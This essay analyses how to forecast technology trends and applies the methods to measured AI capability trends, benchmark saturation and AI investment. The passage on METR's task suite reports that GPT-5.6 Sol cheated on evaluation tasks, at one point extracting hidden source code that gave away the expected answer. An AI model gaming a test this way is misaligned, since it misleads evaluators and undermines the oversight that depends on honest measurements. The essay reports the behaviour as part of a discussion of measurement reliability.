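The forecast should use a measure with no built-in ceiling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems get nearly everything right. Nobody can extend a trend in such a score for a decade. The forecast should also name a number and a date. O'Reilly's textbook chapter, *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, notes that many old forecasts were too ambiguous for anyone to tell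 whether they came true. George Wise's 1976 review covered forecasts he could judge in 18 areas of technology, and the share that had come true ranged from 18% for housing to 78% in the best area.

The next step is to take logarithms and work with the yearly changes. If a measure rises from 100 to 180, 210 and 400 in successive years, the changes are 0.59, 0.15 and 0.64. Their average, 0.46, is an estimate of the drift, and their standard deviation, 0.27, is an estimate of the volatility. Using changes also avoids mistaking a shared trend for a relationship, since two series that both follow a trend will look closely related even if neither affects the other. Lafond and colleagues found a warning sign of this in about half of their cases when they compared the levels of costs and cumulative production.

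The record should be as long as possible, provided it measures the same thing throughout. A forecaster who picks the starting year after looking at the chart can get almost any slope. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgartner, Way and colleagues list biased data selection among the faults that make technology forecasts unreliable. One remedy is to repeat the forecast with several starting years. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), a study of the cost of launching payloads into orbit, finds signs that costs have fallen faster with experience since 2010. Its main scenario extends the growth in payloads since 2010, and two others extend the growth over the last ten and the last thirty years.

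The forecast should be a range that covers both future shocks and the error in the estimated drift, as Farmer and Lafond's formula does. If the technology improves in rare steps, the range should include the case in which no step occurs. Even well-tested methods give wide ranges. Wagenvoort and colleagues' 90% interval for solar power supply in 2050 runs from 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16.

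The forecaster should then split the growth into spending, price-performance and efficiency, and ask how long each can continue. CSET's *AI and Compute* applied this kind of check to the computing used to train the largest AI models. If the trend at the time had continued, by the end of 2025 training a single model would have required every graphics chip in every data centre for three years. The trend therefore had to slow before then. This conclusion did not require an exact count of the chips, because twice as many would have delayed the date by only one doubling time.

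Finally, the forecast needs a probability that the slope will change for good.

### A trend that may stall

Suppose a measure doubles every year, with a 10% chance each year that growth slows permanently to one doubling every four years. Simple extrapolation gives ten doublings in ten years, or 1,024-fold growth.

With $p$ for the yearly chance of a stall, the chance of reaching year $t$ without one is $(1-p)^t$. If the stall begins after $t$ years and the measure then makes $s$ doublings a year, growth over $T$ years is

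$$G = 2^{\,t+s(T-t)}.$$

The chance of no stall in ten years is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The median forecast assumes that the stall begins after 6.6 years, when the chance that one has begun reaches 50% (the solution of $0.9^t = 0.5$). The measure doubles 6.6 times before the stall and 0.86 times in the remaining 3.4 years, so it grows about 170-fold, a sixth of the growth that simple extrapolation predicts.

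| Stall begins | Chance of a stall by then | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 10% | 9.5-fold |
| After 2.7 years | 25% | 23-fold |
| After 6.6 years | 50% | about 170-fold |
| Not within ten years | | 1,024-fold |

The most likely single outcome is still 1,024-fold growth, even though growth will probably be much lower. The average over all outcomes is about 450-fold, and four fifths of that average comes from the 35% of cases without a stall. A forecaster who gives one number should therefore say whether it is the median, the average or the most likely value.

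Ordinary shocks widen the range further. Farmer and Lafond's relation between drift and volatility implies yearly shocks of about 0.55 for a measure that doubles every year. Over ten years, these add up to a standard deviation of 1.73, or a factor of 5.6. Without a stall, 80% of outcomes would lie between about 110-fold and 9,400-fold growth. With the possible stall, that range becomes about 5-fold to 3,600-fold. Both ranges are too narrow because they assume the forecaster knows the original drift exactly. But the second is also widened by counting some breaks twice, since the data used to estimate volatility already included a few.

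Changing the two assumptions shows which one matters more. These are the medians, without ordinary shocks:

| Yearly chance of a stall | No stall in ten years | No growth after the stall | One doubling in four years | One doubling in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1,024-fold | 1,024-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 10% | 35% | 96-fold | 170-fold | 310-fold |
| 20% | 11% | 9-fold | 28-fold | 94-fold |
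| 30% | 3% | 4-fold | 15-fold | 63-fold |

The yearly chance of a stall affects the median far more than growth after the stall does. Doubling that chance from 10% to 20% divides the median by six, while removing all growth after the stall divides it by only 1.8. At 5%, the median is the same as in the simple extrapolation, because a stall within ten years is less likely than not.

For someone preparing for a bad outcome, the growth rate after a stall matters more than the yearly chance of one. With a 10% yearly chance of a stall, there is a one in ten chance that total growth will be 9.5-fold or less. That 9.5-fold figure falls to 2-fold if growth stops completely after the stall, and rises to 45-fold if the measure still doubles every two years. Changing the yearly chance has less effect: the figure is 16-fold at 5% and 7-fold at 20%.

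The evidence for either number is weak. Even twenty years without a stall don't show that stalls are rare. If the yearly chance of a stall were 14%, a trend would still run that long about 5% of the time, so the record can't confidently rule out any yearly chance below 14%. Across that range, the median growth over the next ten years could be anywhere from about 60-fold to 1,024-fold. A five-year record can't rule out a yearly chance of 45%. Forecasters also tend to study trends because they have lasted, which makes an unbroken run even less informative.

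A few historical cases suggest how fast a trend might continue after a stall. Growth in processor clock speed and airliner speed fell to almost nothing. On the logarithmic scale, growth in the performance per dollar of general-purpose processors fell to about a fifth of its earlier rate, and hard disk density grew at about a third of the rate that Kryder and Kim had expected. A quarter of the old rate is within this range, but these cases are famous breaks, so they can't be used to estimate how often trends break. The example also leaves out accelerations, such as the one in launch costs, which a full forecast would also assign a probability.

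### How simple methods have scored

Nagy and colleagues tested six laws on 62 technologies, each with between 10 and 39 years of unbroken data on cost and production. They tested Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, and Goddard's law, which uses annual production on the theory that costs fall because of economies of scale. The other two laws combined cumulative production with either annual production or time.

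For each law they made hindcasts from regression lines, for every possible starting year and horizon, and measured the errors on a base-10 logarithmic scale. This gave 37,745 errors. Since the errors from one technology overlap and resemble one another, they fitted a statistical model that allowed for this. The square root of the error grew roughly in a straight line with the horizon. With values from the middle of their estimates, the error $e$ after $h$ years is given by

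$$\sqrt{|e|} \approx 0.175+0.025\,h.$$

A typical forecast was off by about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of nearly 3 after twenty.

Wright's law made the best forecasts, and those from Moore's law were nearly as good. Goddard's law was worse over short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters in addition to the scale of production. The law that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its errors on new data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. This is overfitting, in which a model's extra parameters fit noise in the past data. The typical error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so the choice of law matters less than how predictable the technology is.

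Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly distinguish between the laws with their data, because production grew exponentially in almost every case. For the same reason, the errors in their test show how well a trend continues while its market is expanding, but little about what happens when a technology stalls because buyers or investors leave.

Later tests by researchers at Oxford have the same weakness. In their hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law the actual production of the later years, which a real forecaster would not have known, and it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to past data on four energy technologies, again with the actual later production. For solar power, wind power and batteries, most later costs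 fell within the 95% ranges. The forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water and have a short, volatile record.

### Trends against experts

Trend forecasts have usually beaten expert forecasts where researchers have scored both. Meng, Way and colleagues made the most careful comparison, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They took experts' earlier cost forecasts for six energy technologies, generated others from past data with versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, and compared both sets with actual costs in 2019.

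The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, quoting the researchers, reports that the models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. But the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead. The costs of energy technologies also tend to move together, so these six provide less evidence than six independent cases would. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are better in general. For a new technology with no data, experts may be the only source.

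Both methods produced median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies, probably because policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Wind power shows how forecasts can end up too high. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that, over five years, each doubling of experience with onshore wind cut costs by 35% to 46%, two to four times the long-term rate. Most experts didn't anticipate this, but extending the long-term trend would have missed it too. *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*, by Beiter, Wiser and colleagues, reports that a new panel in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what experts had predicted in 2015.

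Experts were also too pessimistic about batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts in which the price of battery packs falls to about $100 per kilowatt-hour by 2050. The price reached that level in 2024. The article extends the learning curve, in which the price falls 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and arrives at $27 in 2050, which would take only about four more doublings. Production has been growing by 60% a year. At that rate, four doublings would take six years, and growth until 2050 would bring the price below one dollar. The forecast therefore depends mainly on when the growth of production slows, which can't be worked out from the learning curve.

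Large energy models did even worse. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of the cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and was always below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a fall of 23%, while the cost fell by 80%. Extending solar power's long-run decline of about 10% a year would have predicted a fall of 65%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the modellers meant the figures to show what would follow from particular assumptions, not to be forecasts. But the errors mattered because governments used the figures to judge what climate policy would cost.

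Experts are also overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that actual values fall outside experts' ranges too often. Experts may do better when they judge a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each project needs customising, and researchers then look up how quickly the costs of similar technologies have fallen. In a test on three energy technologies, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The test was small, but the method suits technologies with little cost history of their own.

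### When to override a trend

Forecasters disagree about what to do when a trend shows no sign of slowing but someone has identified a reason why it should end. Some would keep extending the trend, because predictions of coming limits have often been wrong. Others would forecast that it will end, because a trend continues only as long as its causes do.

One reason to keep the trend is that an obstacle is usually visible before its solution. Energy modellers often assumed a floor below which the cost of solar power would never fall, and costs repeatedly fell below it. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for such floors. Moore's law has a similar history. According to an article on Tufts University's website, Erich Bloch, an IBM expert who later led the National Science Foundation, predicted its end as early as 1988, and others in the 1990s expected the rising cost of factories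 to end it. A long trend also already includes the effects of past obstacles. If engineers met a serious problem every few years and the trend continued anyway, lowering the forecast because of the next problem counts the same difficulty twice.

The case for overriding the trend is that past tests provide little evidence about what happens when its causes fail. Nagy and colleagues' data included almost no technologies whose production stopped growing. Way and colleagues note that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant, so the successful hindcasts come from a select group. Trend extrapolation has also failed badly at times. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams derived a general law of acceleration from the doubling of coal extraction. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line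 to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful argument for long exponential trends. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but expects a new technology to take over each time. That describes the history of chips fairly well, but it depends on the next technology arriving on time, which did not happen with hard disks. Tankwa (2026) argues in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that S-curves summarise what has happened without explaining it, and that careless use of them can make a transition seem inevitable.

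The dispute is partly about how often people warn of limits that then turn out not to matter. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of a stall this year, and that warnings of a limit precede 90% of stalls. If similar warnings also appear in 60% of years without a stall, hearing one raises the chance only to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.6} = 14\%.$$

If they appear in only 10% of those years, the chance rises to 50%. General predictions that a technology must soon stop improving are of the first kind. A warning is more informative if it includes a calculated limit for the method in use and no working replacement is ready. Processors met both conditions in the early 2000s and hard disks did by 2014, but the floors in the solar models met neither.

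By comparison, a single slow year is weak evidence of a stall. In the worked example, ordinary shocks are so large that a year of growth at exactly the slower rate would raise the chance that a stall had begun from 10% to only 15%.

A forecaster can take a warning seriously by raising the yearly chance of a stall, without replacing the trend with a flat line. In the example, raising that chance from 10% to 20% lowers the median from 170-fold to 28-fold but leaves an 11% chance that the trend continues for the whole decade. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to choose in advance which observations would make them reassess their plans. The same rule would help both forecasters who expect the trend to continue and those who expect it to stall, because it is easy to dismiss a warning, or to find one, after seeing which way the trend has gone.

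## What the measured trends in AI capability show

AI models have improved so fast that two or three years of data cover a large change, but the records are short and fast trends are usually volatile. The best-known record tracks the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, though the model may finish much sooner.

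### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between a second and more than 20 hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies on estimates. Each model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. For a task that takes a person time $t$, the chance of success is

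$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR (2026) estimates that $h$ is 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The model's slope is about 0.6, so its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or roughly 70 minutes.

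The length of the horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. The people METR times are also new to each task, like a contractor on the first day, so someone who already knew the code would usually be faster.

### What the starting year does to the trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. The longest horizon in its table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending each trend from there for two years gives very different forecasts:

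| Models released | Doubling time | Growth over two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 260 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold | 1,600 hours |

In 40-hour weeks, the first forecast is less than two weeks of work and the last is forty.

Part of the difference comes from slow progress between March 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes at the start of that period. Fourteen months later, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes, but the long-run trend would have more than quadrupled GPT-4's. A trend line that begins in 2024 therefore starts at the end of a slow period. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled six times in 18 months, or about every 93 days. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, it doubled 6.5 times in 32 months, or about every 150 days. Extending the 89-day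 trend assumes that there won't be another such slow period.

### Is the acceleration real?

Chance could account for some of the faster growth since 2024. Doubling every 197 days is a drift of 1.29 a year, and doubling every 89 days is a drift of 2.86. If the relation that Farmer and Lafond found between drift and volatility holds here, yearly shocks to the slower trend should have a standard deviation of about 1.0, and average annual growth over two years should have one of 0.71. The faster drift is then 2.2 standard deviations above the slower one, or 1.8 if good years cluster. That would be fairly good evidence of a change if people had chosen 2024 as the starting point in advance, but they chose it after noticing the fast growth. The relation also comes from technologies that improved more slowly, so the true volatility could be quite different.

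The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. The January suite replaced an earlier suite of 170 tasks, on which the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days. On the old tasks, the horizon grew from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, doubling every 159 days. On the new tasks, the same two models had horizons of 3.6 and 214 minutes, which implies a doubling every 109 days.

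The time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Some of the rapid growth in that period probably reflects the flat difficulty of the tasks more than improvement in the models.

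This doesn't explain the later growth. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, about a year later, the horizon rose twelvefold, doubling about every 100 days, and all of that growth came above 30 minutes. Even METR's much lower estimate for Opus 4.6 on private tasks alone, 7 hours 11 minutes, implies a doubling about every 125 days. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but growth after the easy stretch was well above the long-run rate.

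*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, reports that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within a month of using that trend to make forecasts for the year, the staff member found those for software engineering much too conservative. However, *METR Time Horizons* notes that the first sign of acceleration rested on six data points. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

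The time horizon has probably grown faster since 2023 than before. But a forecast that uses the 89-day doubling time depends on a start date at the end of a wait for improvement, and on the part of the trend that covers easy tasks.

### Where the task suite runs out

Until March 2026, METR's fitting program penalized steep curves, which flattened every curve slightly. Because the suite has few long tasks to constrain the fit, this raised the estimated task length at which the strongest models' success rate fell to 50%. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%. That is only a month of progress at the post-2024 rate, so the mistake hardly matters to a long forecast, but METR's follow-up checks found that the estimates were more sensitive to other factors.

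If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a better result than it actually achieved, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. This is because its occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the estimate. The drop to 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks came almost entirely from a few public machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) Human times are uncertain too. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it thinks that correcting for errors in task lengths could lower the Opus 4.6 estimate by 25% to 40%. Data are also limited for shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where the frontier was in 2025.

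An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But errors that affect only long tasks would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short.

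In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three results, depending on how it counts such attempts:

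| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about twenty months of progress at the post-2023 rate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. That may well be right, but the conclusion isn't new evidence for the trend because it relies partly on it.

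### The S-curve reading

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, fell on 6 June 2025. Horizons were around 100 minutes at that point, so the implied ceiling is a little over three hours.

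The early inflection depends heavily on Ge and colleagues' choice to minimise the squared error in minutes. Giving GPT-4 a horizon of zero instead of 5 minutes adds only 25 to the total, while making GPT-5's horizon 10% too low adds about 190. The newest few models therefore determine the fit, and most of the six-year record has almost no influence. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so equal percentage errors count equally. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the methods have different aims.

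Later models exceeded the ceiling. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on METR's newer tasks than on the old ones, so the equivalent ceiling on the new suite is perhaps five hours. Opus 4.6 was well above that on either estimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even the lowest of the three estimates was 11.3 hours, and the lower end of its interval was five hours.

Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two parts, which is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, meaning training that teaches it to work through a problem before answering:

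$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl[1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr]$$

Here $d$ is the model's release date, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. Both $b$ and $r$ follow S-curves, and $r$ applies only to models trained to reason. As with successive generations of chips, the second curve can keep the total rising while the first levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then slows and finally flattens. Their fit puts the inflection point of basic ability in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026.

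After June 2026, each part can at most double, so the horizon can grow less than fourfold. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, then falls below it. By that time the leading models were near or beyond the 16-hour limit of METR's test suite, so we can't yet tell from the horizon data which forecast is right. The model is also built on the assumption that no advance comparable to reasoning will follow, and Ge and colleagues say the data are not enough to determine whether one will.

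METR objects to logistic fits in general because it has seen no slowing, and without slowing the data can't show where a ceiling would be. This is a good reason not to believe any particular estimate of a ceiling, but it doesn't make a ceiling unlikely. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and present the plateau as an alternative.

### Waits and steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index

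The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Harder tests can then take over as old ones fill up. A fixed gain in points multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by a fixed factor, so a straight line on this index is comparable to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give these scores:

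| Model | Date | Score | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The acceleration was less smooth than the table suggests. In the first interval, the best score stayed almost flat for a year after GPT-4 and then rose sharply, especially with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in September 2024. Assuming the flat year added almost nothing, the index rose about 16 points in the next nine months, a rate of more than 20 a year. From o1 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose by 14 points a year. A forecaster who used only the flat year would have predicted a stall, and one who used only the next nine months would have predicted growth 50% faster than what followed.

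METR's time horizon shows the same wait after GPT-4. This agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of METR's tasks explains the wait, although the two measures cover many of the same models and are far from independent.

A second change of pace may have begun in late 2025. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though METR calls that share very uncertain.

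Whether this is a new slope or another jump depends partly on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in slope, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the data and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. METR's new trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an old one of about 15. The predicted gain over the next year is therefore about 15 points for a jump alone, 25 for a jump with dprkay's steeper slope, and 29 for METR's trend.

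The evidence for a steeper slope is stronger than a few high scores alone would be, because METR also identified a cause. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the explanation. METR also warns that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the change look larger than it is.

### What a score out of 100 hides

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In the foundation's published results, the best score by a frontier model rose from 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026 to 30.2% in July (Claude Opus 5) and 62.7% in early September (GPT-6 Astra). The three scores are comparable because they all used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

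In percentage points, progress more than tripled in speed, from about 7 points a month to 24. The change disappears if one uses the logarithm of the odds,

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s},$$

where $s$ is the score as a fraction. This rises from −5.3 to −0.8 and then to 0.5, which is about 1.1 a month in the first period and 1.0 in the second. If it kept rising by 1.0 a month, the score would follow this path:

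| Months after September 2026 | Score | Gain during the month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 19 points |
| 2 | 93% | 11 points |
| 3 | 97% | 5 points |
| 4 | 99% | 2 points |

A chart of these scores would show a surge in the summer and a plateau by the new year, although the underlying rate never changed. Three results are too few to establish that the rate was steady, and log-odds are only one reasonable way to remove the cap on scores. Even so, neither the surge nor a later plateau would be strong evidence about ability. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 may reach their maximum well within the two years that Sarma and colleagues give for leading benchmarks.

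The harness affects scores here as much as it affects time horizons. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. In log-odds, the gap equals about six months of progress at the earlier rate. Such comparisons become less reliable near 100%, where the difference between 99% and 99.9% alone equals more than two months of progress.

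### Work that is harder to score

All of these measures favour tasks that a program can check. Developers can also train models most easily on such tasks, so the measured trends may overstate progress elsewhere. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is meant to cover a wider range of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Results were weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

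Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the models handle far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart predicted. Four months could easily fall within an ordinary wait between jumps, and is too short to show whether real work trails the benchmarks by a fixed delay or improves at a slower rate. Real work is also harder to measure consistently than a fixed set of tasks.

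## What falling returns on AI investment would do to capability growth

AI models have improved as companies have bought more computing power to develop and run them. Much of the growth in computing power comes from companies spending more each year. If they expected lower returns, they would spend less than planned, and progress would depend more on cheaper chips and better methods.

### What the companies spend and earn

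Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* report the main figures. US rules require the annual accounts to be audited, but not the quarterly ones. OpenAI is still private, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the Financial Times verified them.

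Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest operators of data centres, publish results every quarter. Fitzgerald (2026) adds up their spending plans in *Follow the CAPEX*. A Turkish news article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, compares their spending with the cash their businesses bring in.

| Company | Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
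| Anthropic | Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Audited, under US rules |
| Anthropic | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company-stated |
| Anthropic | Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | Company-stated |
| Anthropic | Future commitments, nearly all for compute | $895 billion | Company-stated |
| OpenAI | Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI | Operating loss, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Audited, leaked |
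| Four data-centre operators | Capital spending, January to September 2026 | $497 billion | Press total of company figures |
| Four data-centre operators | Operating cash flow, same months | $498 billion | Press total of company figures |
| Four data-centre operators | Capital spending planned for 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company-stated |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of it came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into its shares, according to CNBC, quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). The operating loss is therefore a better measure of how the business is performing.

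The four operators now spend all the cash their businesses bring in. In the same months of 2025, they spent $257 billion of the $402 billion they brought in. Since then, their spending has risen 93% and their cash flow 24%. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45 billion more than they brought in during the third quarter, while Microsoft had $19 billion left over.

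Borrowing covers part of the gap. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four operators and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America forecast that the largest operators could spend $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they bring in.

Anthropic has to pay $70 billion of its commitments within twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts its funds before the listing at $131 billion, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that it raised over $107 billion in November. Together, these funds would cover more than three years of payments at that rate, but only about a quarter of all its commitments. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion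 on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

### What would remain if spending went flat

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four operators' capital spending rose from about $250 billion in 2024 to about $730 billion in 2026, or 71% a year. On the logarithmic scale, the difference between the two growth rates gives a rough estimate for price-performance:

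$$\underbrace{0.92}_{\text{new compute}} = \underbrace{0.54}_{\text{spending}} + \underbrace{0.38}_{\text{price-performance}}$$

By this estimate, spending accounts for nearly 60% of the growth, and a dollar buys about 46% more compute each year. AI probably takes a rising share of capital spending, so spending on AI chips has probably grown faster than 71% a year, and the 46% figure may be too high.

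If spending went flat, purchases of new compute would at first grow by 46% a year instead of 150%. Growth in total installed compute would slow more gradually, because one year's purchases nearly equal all earlier purchases combined. If no chips wore out, the total would grow about 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.8-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, so researchers would feel the change only after a delay.

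Growth could also slow without any loss of confidence. If the four operators' spending grew only as fast as their cash flow, at 24% a year, purchases of new compute would grow 1.8-fold a year, which is about two thirds of the present growth rate on a logarithmic scale.

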